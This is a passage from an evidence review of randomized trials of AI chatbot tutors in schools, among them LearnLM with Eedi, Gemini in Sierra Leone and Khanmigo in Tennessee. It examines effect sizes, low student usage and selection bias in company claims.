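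Scripts take a lot of time to write because they need a branch for every likely answer, and a broad category of answers can miss the difference between a child who nearly understands and one who doesn't. A language model might fix some of these weaknesses, which is why Xu and colleagues see promise in generative AI. But they think it may be premature to use it widely in children's media until research establishes that it is safe and has educational value.

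A company could take a middle course by having a language model interpret the child's answer while people write the replies, or by limiting a generated conversation to one book, much as in the trial with English learners. The existing results are a reasonable basis for expecting such a product to work, though its maker would still need to test it. There is much less evidence on freer conversation. *Tinker Tales* (2026), for example, describes ten children aged six to eight making up stories with an AI agent at home. Two versions of the agent asked different kinds of questions, but the researchers wanted to see how the stories developed and did not set out to compare the versions.

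Xu now has a grant to study AI companions with young children and their caregivers. Klingenstein, the funder, says on its project page (*Harvard Graduate School of Education*) that the study will provide "the first causal evidence" to guide age recommendations and the design of AI toys.

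## Trials of chatbot tutors with school pupils

Pupils who can read and type can use chatbot tutors such as Khanmigo. Researchers have run randomized trials of such tutors in Europe, Africa, Asia and North America, and several found gains. But the pupils who gained usually had support beyond the chatbot. In some trials a teacher planned the lesson around the chatbot, and in one a human tutor approved each message before the pupil saw it.

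### How a chatbot tutor works

When a pupil turns 2(x + 3) = 14 into 2x + 3 = 14, an intelligent tutoring system has rules for recognizing the mistake and a message ready for it. A chatbot tutor has no such rules or messages, and relies on a language model that receives the whole conversation as text. The model builds a reply piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation based on patterns it learned in training. It can therefore respond to things nobody planned for, such as a pupil who explains half an idea or asks why brackets exist.

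The chatbot can reply incorrectly, for example by praising a wrong step or explaining an equation other than the pupil's. Older software can be wrong too, but it makes the same mistake for every pupil, so its developers can find and fix it. A chatbot's mistakes are harder to find and fix because each may appear only once.

Without instructions to tutor, a general chatbot will usually solve the problem for the pupil. Developers discourage this with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the pupil's first message. The prompt might tell the model to ask one question at a time and never to state the answer. Models follow such instructions most of the time. In Google's Sierra Leone trial of Guided Learning, Gemini's tutoring mode, 76.4 percent of the chatbot's messages contained a question meant to move pupils forward and 2.1 percent gave a solution. Another Gemini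 model classified the messages, so these figures are approximate.

Some developers also fine-tune the model by training it further on a relatively small set of examples of good teaching. Google did this to make LearnLM, a version of Gemini.

A platform can also give the model information it would otherwise have to guess. The British math platform Eedi uses multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a particular misconception. When a pupil picks one, Eedi sends the model the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding, so the model only has to talk the pupil through a misunderstanding that people have already identified. Other additions work outside the conversation, such as an algorithm that chooses the next problem or a person who checks the messages. Most trials test several of these additions together, so a good result rarely shows which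 one helped.

### How many good trials there are

The Stanford review by Fesler and colleagues covered more than 800 papers collected by October 2025. Twenty had strong causal evidence, and none of those was a study of US school pupils using AI. Much of the research was on adults or took place in artificial conditions, such as a single 20-minute session.

That "none" is out of date. Walker, Fesler and colleagues published an update on November 10, 2026, which added 32 papers and brought the total to 52. Five of the new papers involve pupils in US schools, but one of these had only 58 participants, and another analyzed records from an online math program without testing a tutor.

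Most studies of AI tools for students still involve university students. Only 17 of the 42 papers on such tools in Walker and colleagues' collection include school pupils, going by the samples they list. The collection consists mostly of papers posted online before peer review. It leaves out some important work, including the trials in Ghana and Nigeria described below, so 52 is better read as a minimum.

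### A human behind every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The pupils already used Eedi for an hour a week in math. Whenever they got the first question in a short unit wrong, 91 of the pupils saw a pre-written hint about the likely misconception, and the other 74 got a live chat with a tutor.

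Each of those chats was also randomized. In some, a qualified teacher wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM drafted them and the teacher approved, edited or replaced each one before sending it. The screen looked the same either way. These were the results:

| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the question they had just missed | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
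| Got any question in the unit right after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because it measures whether pupils could answer a new question before getting help with it. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors was 5.5 percentage points (95 percent interval −1.4 to 12.4), and the LearnLM team estimates a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was better. That is encouraging, but the interval includes no difference, and the paper's summary gives the 5.5 points without the interval. Each new unit built directly on the one before, so this was a modest test of transfer. The same pupils switched between the two kinds of tutoring from one chat to the next, so the trial could not measure the effect of a term with either.

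The advantage over pre-written hints is much clearer, at 10 points, but every pupil in that comparison had a teacher at the other end of the chat. Stanford SCALE, the university group behind the reviews, therefore goes too far in its *Research Notes* when it says the trial suggests that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own."

The teachers sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. Their edits to the rest suggest what might go wrong if no one checked the drafts. About 44 percent of the edits adjusted the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. One teacher said that "quite often the students just got frustrated." About a fifth of the edits changed the tone, for example by removing emojis that pupils found fake.

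Factual mistakes were rarer. The tutors found five, which the LearnLM team reports as 0.1 percent of 3,617 drafts. However, the tutors looked for mistakes among the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count excludes any errors in drafts they approved. LearnLM was also given a diagnosis of the pupil's misunderstanding each time, and a chatbot that had to work this out itself would probably make more errors.

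Eedi and Google have since run a larger trial. Eedi's blog post *Launched* describes 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10, aged roughly 12 to 15, at ten schools. The company promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early December. The design fixes several weaknesses of the first trial. According to the trial's public registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026), pupils were to stay in one group throughout and take STAR Maths, an independent standardized test, to measure their learning. One group gets fixed practice material, another gets a human tutor, and two get AI tutors, only one of which knows the pupil's history. A human still approves the messages in both AI groups, so this trial won't test how well the AI does alone either.

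### Lessons built around a chatbot

In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils read Gemini's messages without anyone checking them first. The trial included 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 grade 7 and 8 math classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, Google and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning in two of their four weekly math periods for eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons. Both groups spent the same time on math, so extra math time would not explain a gain.

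The teacher introduced each topic, then pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing and the other taking notes, before a class discussion. Teachers had a day's training, wrote the opening prompts and walked around helping pairs who were stuck. A local charity also stationed someone at every school to charge the devices and fix technical problems. Google describes the program as a combination of teaching structure, teachers, classmates and AI rather than a technological fix.

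An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the test and scored it without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics taught during the trial and half were broader. Classes that used Gemini scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than those that didn't. Although Google, which makes Gemini, ran the trial, it is one of the better trials of a chatbot tutor because the test was independent, the Gemini classes had no extra lesson time, and the analysis plan was registered in advance.

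The size of the effect is less certain. Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) calculated beforehand, in the trial's registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, that the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.257. Given the trial's actual margin of error, an estimate had to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is, say, 0.15, the trial could have produced a significant result only by overestimating it, so a repeat may well find a smaller effect.

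In this trial, stronger pupils benefited more, although companies often present AI tutors as help for children who are behind. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in a pupil's starting score. If the relationship is a straight line, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one below gained about 0.06, which is close to nothing. Google suspects that motivation, reading skills and unfamiliarity with computers held the weaker pupils back.

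*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria. Pupils in their first year of senior secondary school, typically about 15, practiced English after school for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers guided the sessions. Pupils given a place in the program scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. On English alone, the program's main focus, they scored 0.23 standard deviations higher. The comparison pupils had no after-school program, so some or all of the gain could have come from the extra hours of supervised English.

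Extra time also complicates the result from Ghana. Rori is a math tutor that pupils message through WhatsApp, so it works on a basic phone with a weak connection. Its developers wrote the short lessons and practice questions in advance, so it is partly a chatbot tutor and partly an older kind of program. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel et al., 2024) compared about 1,000 pupils in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools. Pupils at the Rori schools used it for two half-hour sessions a week for eight months, on top of their normal math lessons, and their scores improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than other pupils' scores. An extra hour of math a week would probably help most children, however they spent it. With only 11 schools, one good principal or one teachers' strike could also noticeably change the result.

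### Revising for exams

In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) tested Medly, a British AI tutor for exam revision, against a tougher comparison. The pupils were in Years 9 and 10, mostly aged 13 to 15, and were studying for GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16. Each pupil revised one science topic their class had already covered. Half did a weekly 30-minute activity on Medly for four weeks. The others spent the same time revising however they liked, and some used other revision websites.

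Medly's language models use material for the particular exam course. Pupils practice writing full answers, and the program marks them against the exam board's criteria. On a test marked out of 35, pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 and the others averaged 11.39, adjusted for their earlier scores. The effect size was 0.33, with a 95 percent interval from 0.18 to 0.48, and the estimates were positive in physics, chemistry and biology.

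Of the pupils who took the first test, 31 percent never took the second. The loss was 33.2 percent in the comparison group and 27.7 percent in the Medly group, a gap too wide to meet the What Works Clearinghouse's cautious rule for dropout. This could bias the result in either direction, because nobody knows how the missing pupils would have scored.

The test may also have suited Medly's users, because they had spent four weeks writing answers for an AI to mark and an AI also marked the test first. Class teachers then checked the marks, and they may have known which pupils had used Medly. The gain could still be real. Harrison and colleagues are reasonably cautious about it, calling it a "provisional causal signal" and asking others to repeat the trial.

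The argument for quick trials is good. A conventional evaluation can take years, and by the end the company that makes the tutor may be selling a different product. Even the eight-week program in Sierra Leone started on one version of Gemini and finished on another.

### Does the chatbot itself help?

All of the trials so far compared a package that included a chatbot with something else. To find out what the chatbot adds, researchers have to give both groups the same package and leave the chatbot out of one.

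Walker and colleagues summarize a trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, separate from the Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low, with 6,997 US pupils in grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14). All the pupils practiced math on the same platform, and a random group also had an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. The tutor slowed pupils down, so they completed fewer questions, and they did no better overall on a later test. Among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, the tutor improved results on one practiced question but not on the broader measure. That improvement could easily be luck, since it was the only good result among several.

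This is the largest randomized trial of a chatbot tutor in US schools in the Stanford collection, and it should worry companies that have added a chatbot to an existing program. Practice with immediate marking already teaches a good deal, so a conversation about each problem has to teach enough to make up for the problems the pupil no longer has time to do. The trial tested only one tutor, though, and a better one might teach enough.

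In the Taipei trial, 770 students used the same GPT-4o tutor throughout a five-month Python course, but the order of their practice problems differed. Half got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose each problem using signals that a language model extracted from the student's behavior. This second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification exam taken without AI help. Beginners and students at lower-tier schools benefited most, the reverse of the pattern in Sierra Leone. The gains did not come from doing more problems or harder ones, and the researchers think the students may have been more engaged.

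More elaborate instructions to the model have not reliably improved learning. In a German trial with 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9, Fütterer and colleagues compared ordinary ChatGPT with versions that prompted pupils to use study strategies or to think about why the material was useful. Pupils did not learn significantly more with either version. The rule against giving answers may not always be right either. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 US college students, those who immediately saw the answer and an explanation did better on the final test than those who first got encouragement and hints. High school pupils in Turkey did worse with a chatbot that gave answers freely than with one that gave hints, but the first chatbot did not necessarily explain its answers, and teachers had written guidance for the second. Whether students get a good explanation may matter more than when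 they get it.

Heldreth and colleagues found that 58 US high school students learned more neuroscience from Learn Your Way, an AI program that adapts a textbook and adds quizzes, than from a plain digital version of the book. The advantage remained three to seven days later. But quizzes help people remember a text even without AI, and the study could not separate their effect from that of the program's other features.

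Two studies tested Coursemojo, an AI assistant for reading and writing lessons, with sixth graders, who are usually 11 or 12. Its users scored higher than similar pupils on state reading exams, by about 8 points in one study and 10.5 in the other. In the second study, they did no better on a separate commercial test. Neither study was a randomized trial.

The LearnLM team's finding that AI can match a human tutor has met some opposition. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, reports a study in which AI was fast and largely accurate at teaching math but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reports that one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback. The Cambridge and LearnLM findings are compatible, because a qualified teacher corrected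 the AI in the Eedi trial.

### AI that advises the tutor

Another approach is to leave the human tutor in charge and have the AI make suggestions that only the tutor sees. Stanford researchers developed Tutor CoPilot, which does this for online math tutoring. When a pupil makes a mistake, a new tutor may well just give the correct answer, while an expert would ask a question that leads the pupil to it. Tutor CoPilot suggests what an expert might say, and the tutor decides whether to use it.

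The Stanford team tested it for two months with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils at US schools that serve many low-income families. According to Walker and colleagues, access to the suggestions raised the share of pupils who mastered a lesson's topic by 4 to 14 percentage points. Pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors benefited most, which makes sense because an expert tutor has less to learn from expert advice. However, mastering a lesson's topic is a narrow and immediate measure.

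A trial in Turkey suggests that AI for teachers can also backfire. Sungu and colleagues gave teachers of grades 5 to 12 a chatbot for planning lessons, writing tests and other tasks, then followed 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils for a semester. Average exam scores did not change, but pupils became less motivated, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting below-average results. Teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce materials, which they barely revised. Tutor CoPilot, by contrast, makes a suggestion about one pupil's mistake, and the tutor has to read it and decide what to do at that moment.

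Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, reports that the human tutor's involvement seems to be a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing trials that differ in many other ways. None of the trials described here tested the same chatbot with and without a human supervisor.

### University students

Bookbot's blog post cited a two-week physics experiment at Harvard by Kestin and colleagues, one of the most favorable trials of a chatbot tutor. The participants were undergraduates. The researchers wrote correct step-by-step solutions into the tutor's instructions, so it did not have to solve the physics problems. Supplying solutions is probably a good idea for chatbot tutors whatever the students' age.

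Barshay describes a trial with worse results among undergraduates at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. Jing Liu, who also led the Goblins study, randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. The assistant made students less engaged and lowered their grades. The Harvard tutor taught particular lessons that the researchers had planned in detail, whereas the Maryland assistant was available all semester, in subjects from English to biology, and students could use it as they liked. A chatbot subscription bought by a family is closer to the Maryland assistant.

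### What the positive trials have in common

The main trials with good results all gave pupils a structured task, and most had an adult nearby.

| Trial | Pupils | What came with the chatbot | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM on Eedi | Ages 13–15 | Diagnosed mistakes, human approval of every message | Google and Eedi |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone | Age 13 and over | Teacher-planned lessons, work in pairs | Google and Fab AI, with support from Google.org and the Gates Foundation |
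| Copilot in Nigeria | About age 15 | Guided sessions after school | World Bank |
| Rori in Ghana | Grades 3–9 | Prepared lessons, an extra hour of math a week | A team that included staff of Rori's developer |
| Problem order in Taipei | High school | A full course, an algorithm to choose problems | University researchers |
| Medly | Mostly ages 13–15 | Set weekly activities, exam-board criteria | What Worked Education and Durham University |

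None of the trials studied children using an app alone at home with no set work. Most cover math, science and programming, where a platform can give the model a correct answer to work from. The LearnLM team warns that its results are limited evidence for subjects such as history and literature, which depend more on interpretation.

Most of these programs lasted four to nine weeks. In trials of older tutoring software, effects shrank as trials got longer, and chatbots may follow the same pattern. In the Khanmigo trial, which lasted a school year, the effect of assignment was just 0.06 to 0.08. The eight-month Rori trial is an exception to this pattern, though its pupils also had the extra hour of math.

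Companies with a stake in the product helped run three of the six trials. A company's involvement is not enough to dismiss a result. The outside test in Sierra Leone was a stronger safeguard than anything in the Medly trial, even though the Medly trial had independent evaluators. But a company can choose which trials to start and when to publish the results. Public registration helps because anyone can see that a trial took place and ask for its results, as they now can with Eedi's second trial.

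These trials include almost no children under 11. Rori's trial included some, as did the small trial in which English learners aged five to eight read an e-book with an AI agent. Of the 42 student papers in the Stanford collection, only the analysis of records from a math program describes a sample that starts below grade 6. Chris Agnew, who co-wrote the Stanford reviews, says in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that there is "very little research on AI in early childhood or pre-K." Khan Academy nonetheless offers Khanmigo starting in elementary school. Typed conversations require reading, writing and patience, which are harder for an eight-year-old than for a teenager, and even among teenagers in Sierra Leone, the weaker pupils gained little.

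The next large trials will not fill this gap. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a trial of Eedi during the 2026–27 school year, with about 5,900 pupils in UK secondary schools. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes three trials that researchers will run in England in spring and summer 2027. One will compare Gemini's Guided Learning with ordinary math homework support, and another will test pupils without AI one to two weeks after they revise science with a chatbot. All three are for pupils in Years 9 and 10, who are at least 13.

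## How much children use the tutors they are given

Most of the good results so far came from programs in which an adult or the platform assigned pupils to work with the chatbot. Schools and families more often buy access and let children decide when to ask for help. How much a child uses a product is called the dosage, usually measured in minutes or problems per week. Recent studies have found dosages far below what sellers recommend, even when schools set time aside.

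### The Khanmigo trial

Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years, from 2024 to 2026. The pupils were in grades 6 to 8 and behind in math, so their schools already gave them a remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes a day in small groups. In each school, the researchers chose one or two grades at random to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available to help. Of the 53 groups in the study, each made up of one grade in one school, 28 were assigned Khan Academy and 25 kept their usual remedial math.

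In 14 of the 18 schools, the usual math for comparison pupils included other practice software, such as IXL or Zearn, at least some of the time. None of this software included a chatbot. Khan points out that this is the comparison that matters to a district choosing between products.

Pupils assigned to Khan Academy practiced on it for about 30 minutes a week, close to the recommended amount. They attended as many sessions as the comparison pupils, so the program changed what they did in remedial math without adding to it. These were the effects on a standardized math test, in standard deviations:

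| | Effect of assignment | Average share of the year spent in remedial math | Implied effect of a full year in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.02 | 84% | 0.02 |
| Second year | 0.08 | 61% | 0.14 |
| Both years | 0.06 | 72% | 0.09 |

The second year's results look much better than the first's, and pupils practiced more that year, but a gap this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). The two-year figure of 0.06 is not quite statistically significant, though the result of a term-by-term analysis that the researchers had registered in advance was (p = 0.04).

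Khan Academy used pupils' scores on the trial's own test to choose their exercises, so the practice may have prepared them better for that test than for others. Results from Tennessee's state exam, which are still to come, will be a useful check on this.

### What pupils typed

For 563 pupils in the second year, the researchers could match every message to Khanmigo with the exercise the pupil was doing at the time. Of these pupils, 96 percent wrote to it at least once. Khanmigo was one click away, but the median pupil sent it a message on just one practice day in three. A tutor should be most useful after a mistake, yet when an exercise session included one, the median pupil wrote to Khanmigo 17 percent of the time.

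Oreopoulos and Low also sorted the messages by type. The examples here are their paraphrases:

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "10, 6" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Math question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Little effort | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off topic | 9.3% | A request for an essay on the history of pizza |

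A pupil who types just two numbers may be doing as little as possible, or may be answering the question as intended, since Khanmigo teaches through short questions. Pupils asked a question about math or explained their thinking in only about one message in seven.

One pupil wanted the answer because "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again." This was fairly sensible, since the exercise had already been marked. A human tutor would probably have insisted on going over the mistake, but Khanmigo had no way to require this. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way."

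### Two readings of the result

Khan prefers the 0.14 to the smaller figures, and his argument is reasonable. Pupils left remedial math when they caught up, but the researchers kept them in the analysis. By the last term, about two in five of the pupils assigned to Khan Academy had left the sessions where they would have used it, which pulled the average down.

He is less accurate about where the number came from. The researchers divided the effect of assignment, 0.084, by the average share of the second year that pupils spent in the program, 0.61. He writes that they isolated the pupils who stayed for the whole year. They avoided this because it would have made the comparison unfair. If Khan Academy works, it helps some pupils catch up and leave, and those who remain are the ones it helped least. When the researchers tried this comparison as a check, the effect per term was 0.039, almost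 the same as the 0.040 for everyone.

The division assumes that pupils stop benefiting once they leave the sessions. If some of what they learned goes on helping them, 0.14 is too high. That figure also comes from the better of two years, and the figure for both years together is 0.09. The division enlarges the margin of error along with the estimate, so the true figure for the better year could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.28.

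Khan also suggests the effect might have been larger if the pupils who improved most had stayed. But pupils assigned to Khan Academy were not detectably more likely to leave than other pupils, so many of those who left would probably have caught up without it.

Oreopoulos and Low also report the 0.14, but they focus mostly on how little pupils used the tutor, and they credit the gains mainly to structured practice at the right level. Khan acknowledges that emphasis and agrees that use was low. He blames pupils' reluctance to ask for help and a design that waited for them to ask. Either reading offers some encouragement to a district looking for practice software, but the 17 percent is more informative than the 0.14 for a district that wants an AI tutor.

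### Why the tutor's own effect is unknown

Pupils assigned to Khan Academy got exercises matched to their test scores, had to master each skill before moving on, and got Khanmigo. The comparison pupils had none of these, so the trial can measure only the combined effect of all three.

The researchers looked for the tutor's contribution indirectly. An earlier, non-randomized study of Khan Academy without AI found that each hour of practice was associated with a gain of 0.0047 standard deviations on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Pupils in the second year of the Tennessee trial practiced for 10.8 hours. At those rates, practice alone would have added between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations. The measured effect was 0.08, which is about what one would expect if Khanmigo had contributed nothing.

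That doesn't prove the tutor contributed nothing. Struggling pupils usually get less out of each hour of practice, yet these pupils did nearly as well as those in the most efficient classrooms. Oreopoulos and Low think supervised daily sessions explain this, which seems likely, but the tutor may have helped a little. An effect of 0.03, for example, would be far too small for this trial to detect.

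Barshay (2026) writes in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that Khanmigo "didn't add anything," which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers say they can't rule out that it contributed something where pupils did use it. Schools can now switch Khanmigo off, which should make it easier to run a trial with a third group that has Khan Academy without it.

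### A tutor that opens by itself

Khan told Chalkbeat, before the trial came out, that Khanmigo had been a "non-event" for most students. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15 percent of students with access engage with it. The same post gives an average of 269,000 interactions every weekday, so a product's total use can be large even when most students don't engage with it. The post does not define "engage," so the 15 percent can't be compared directly with the Tennessee figures.

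According to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, many students who had to open a separate chat to get help kept guessing, stalled or stopped practicing. The organization has therefore built Khanmigo into the exercises, and Khan says all its partner districts will use the new version in the 2026–27 school year. Barshay writes that in the new version, a pupil who asks for help before trying a problem gets little more than a hint and some encouragement, but after a wrong answer, Khanmigo opens automatically and offers to work through the problem.

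Khan also plans to let pupils count an answer they corrected with Khanmigo's help toward the five they need. That would give the pupil who saw "no point doing it again" a reason to try. It would also make Khan Academy's records harder to interpret, because they would include correct answers that pupils reached with Khanmigo's help.

Opening the tutor automatically may not be enough to get pupils to use it, though the evidence so far is limited. On January 29, 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it, either in general or after mistakes. The new version may do better because it appears just after an error, when a pupil has something to ask about. In Eedi's trial with Google, the platform also started the chat after a mistake. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*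 (2026) tested a different math program in the same Tennessee district and found that a chatbot that opened unprompted made pupils slower but more accurate.

Khan Academy says it is studying whether students can solve the next problem on their own after using Khanmigo, and that early findings are promising. This is a better measure than the number of chats, since students who click through an unwanted conversation would add to that number without learning anything. It would not show whether they remember the method a month later.

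### A reading tutor and human helpers

Younger children used an AI tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which Stanford researchers tested an AI program that gives children stories to read and responds to their reading. One trial had 174 pupils in grades 1 to 5 at after-school programs, and the other had 181 pupils in grades 1 to 3 at two schools. Most of the children in both trials came from low-income families.

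Every child was supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks, depending on the site. The company that provides the program says children typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week. Children who worked on their own averaged 2.2 minutes a week in the after-school trial and 5.2 in the school trial, and nearly half never used the program.

These averages include many weeks when children didn't use the program at all. In the weeks when they did, they averaged 13 minutes in one trial and 26 in the other, which is respectable for a six-year-old. But they used it in only about four weeks of the whole period. This pattern suggests that many planned sessions didn't happen, or that children spent them on something else, so boredom can't explain all of the low use.

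To test whether a person could raise these numbers, the researchers randomly assigned some children to work in groups of two to five with a human helper, either an after-school staff member or a middle school student. Helpers began with a ten-minute chat, kept the children working on the program for 15 minutes, and finished with a few minutes of reflection, but did not teach reading.

Although this plan left only half as much time for the program, children with a helper used it more. The increase was 1.0 minute a week in the after-school trial, which could be due to chance, and 4.4 minutes in the school trial. They also read 71 and 80 percent more stories in the two trials, but the 80 percent increase was only from about 1.1 stories a week to 2.1.

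Reading scores did not improve in either trial. The estimated effects were −0.05 and −0.13, and neither was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, since the helpers added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole after-school trial and 98 minutes over the school trial.

The trials tested whether adding a helper is worthwhile. Both groups had the AI tutor, so neither trial measured its effect against having no tutor, and neither is evidence that the program doesn't teach reading. They do show that a school may get little from the program if it only buys a license and schedules time for it.

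Children at one of the two schools used the tutor much more than children at the other sites. They averaged 18 minutes a week on their own and 27 with a helper, compared with 3 and 5 at the other school. Only 25 children at the higher-use school took part, so the difference may have depended on one or two adults. But it suggests that children in the early grades could reach 30 minutes.

Human help looked more effective in another study. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* describes 635 pupils in grades 5 to 8 who used AI tutoring software alone in the fall and with human tutors in the spring. Time on task rose by 25 percent and growth on a standardized test by 61 percent. These overall figures compare spring with fall, so other changes during the year may have contributed to the gains. The pupils were also older than those in the Stanford trials.

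### The five percent problem

In his April 2024 article *The 5% Problem*, Laurence Holt argued that educational technology tends to help students who are already strong and motivated, according to Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive*. Barshay says the title refers to a rule of thumb that only about 5 percent of students use a product as directed. Sellers often base their claims on those students.

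Suppose a district gives 1,000 pupils a tutor that teaches them nothing. At the end of the year, the average score is 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Fifty pupils use the tutor for the recommended 30 minutes a week. They are diligent children who tend to do what teachers recommend, and they average 66. The other 950 average 59.7. The tutor caused none of this 6.3-point gap, which is an effect size of 0.63.

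A careful analyst would adjust for earlier scores. If the 50 diligent pupils were already 4.3 points ahead a year before, subtracting that leaves a gap of 2 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. This gap remains because diligent pupils also do their homework and pull further ahead during the year. At the rate Accelerate used for Goblins, 0.2 standard deviations is about five extra months of learning. A company could therefore truthfully report that, after adjusting for earlier scores, pupils who used its tutor as recommended gained five months more than pupils with access who didn't, even if the tutor had no effect.

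Suppose instead that the tutor adds 0.2 for those 50 pupils and nothing for the rest. The average effect across all 1,000 is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. A simple randomized trial would need about 160,000 pupils for an effect that small to be twice its standard error. So a company with a good product that few children use has an understandable reason to look only at its regular users, but it can't learn from them whether the product works. A more useful trial would have teachers make sure that the pupils assigned to the product use it, as in Sierra Leone, though the result would apply only to schools willing to do the same.

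Low use also raises the cost per regular user. If a school buys a $15 license for every pupil and one in 20 uses it regularly, the school pays $300 for each regular user.

*AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) reports on an outside evaluation in Utah of Amira, an AI reading tutor that several US states have bought. At-risk readers who used Amira did better than similar pupils who didn't, but only 249 of the 8,036 at-risk pupils in grades 1 to 3 (3 percent) met the recommended usage. An analysis in Louisiana, commissioned by Amira, found better results among pupils who spent more time on the program. Susanna Loeb, one of the researchers behind the Stanford trials, told Jacobson that the result makes sense but doesn't show that Amira caused the difference. Amira's chief executive says that many independent teams have found positive effects.

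The children who use a tutor least are often the ones it was bought to help. In the Stanford trials, children who used the reading tutor on their own tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to be receiving special education. An effective program that mainly reaches children like these could widen the achievement gap it was meant to close.

### Goblins and its regular users

Results for regular users can be hard to interpret even when researchers are careful, as in the Goblins study. About 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to the program during the 2025–26 school year. Those who solved at least two problems a week had a 0.11 advantage, but that result does not come from a randomized trial.

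Teachers chose the problems and decided who would do them, so a pupil's use depended partly on the teacher. Some teachers assigned Goblins to whole classes and others skipped it. If the more energetic teachers used it most, their pupils might have done better even without it. But the district encouraged teachers to use it with struggling pupils. If they did, and the researchers' adjustments didn't fully account for that, the 0.11 could be too low.

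A rough comparison with Khan Academy gives reason to suspect that at least part of the 0.11 gain among regular Goblins users has another cause. Altman says that two problems take about five minutes, so a pupil who did the minimum of 50 problems spent around two hours on Goblins in the year. A gain of 0.11 in two hours is, per hour, at least six times the gain from Khan Academy in its most efficient classrooms. Many regular users did more than the minimum, so the true ratio is smaller. A talking tutor with problems chosen by the teacher may also simply be better.

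Altman writes that heavier users, who did around ten problems a week, "grew almost two school years in a single school year." This includes the year of progress expected without Goblins. He estimates that ten problems take about 25 minutes, and Barshay reports that only 6 percent of pupils used Goblins for at least half an hour a week. The claim therefore probably describes a small minority of pupils, who are also the most likely to differ from their classmates in motivation.

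The study's most encouraging result is that half of the 6,000 pupils reached two problems a week, including some English learners and pupils with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects that pupils liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Comparing one half of a district with the other involves less extreme selection than comparing the keenest 5 percent with everyone else.

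Teachers' control over assignments may have mattered as much as the avatar. Pupils using Khanmigo had to decide to ask for help each time they were stuck, while pupils assigned two problems in Goblins only had to do them. Two problems is also a modest target. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized trial of Goblins, which could show whether meeting that target raises scores.

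## Over-reliance on AI help

Over-reliance means using a tool's help so much that a child learns less than their practice scores suggest. A pupil who asks a chatbot for every answer may learn almost nothing, yet will look like an ideal user in the company's records. In their review, Fesler and colleagues found that AI tools improved students' work while they had access to the tools, but that effects were mixed when they had to work without them.

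### Why easier practice can teach less

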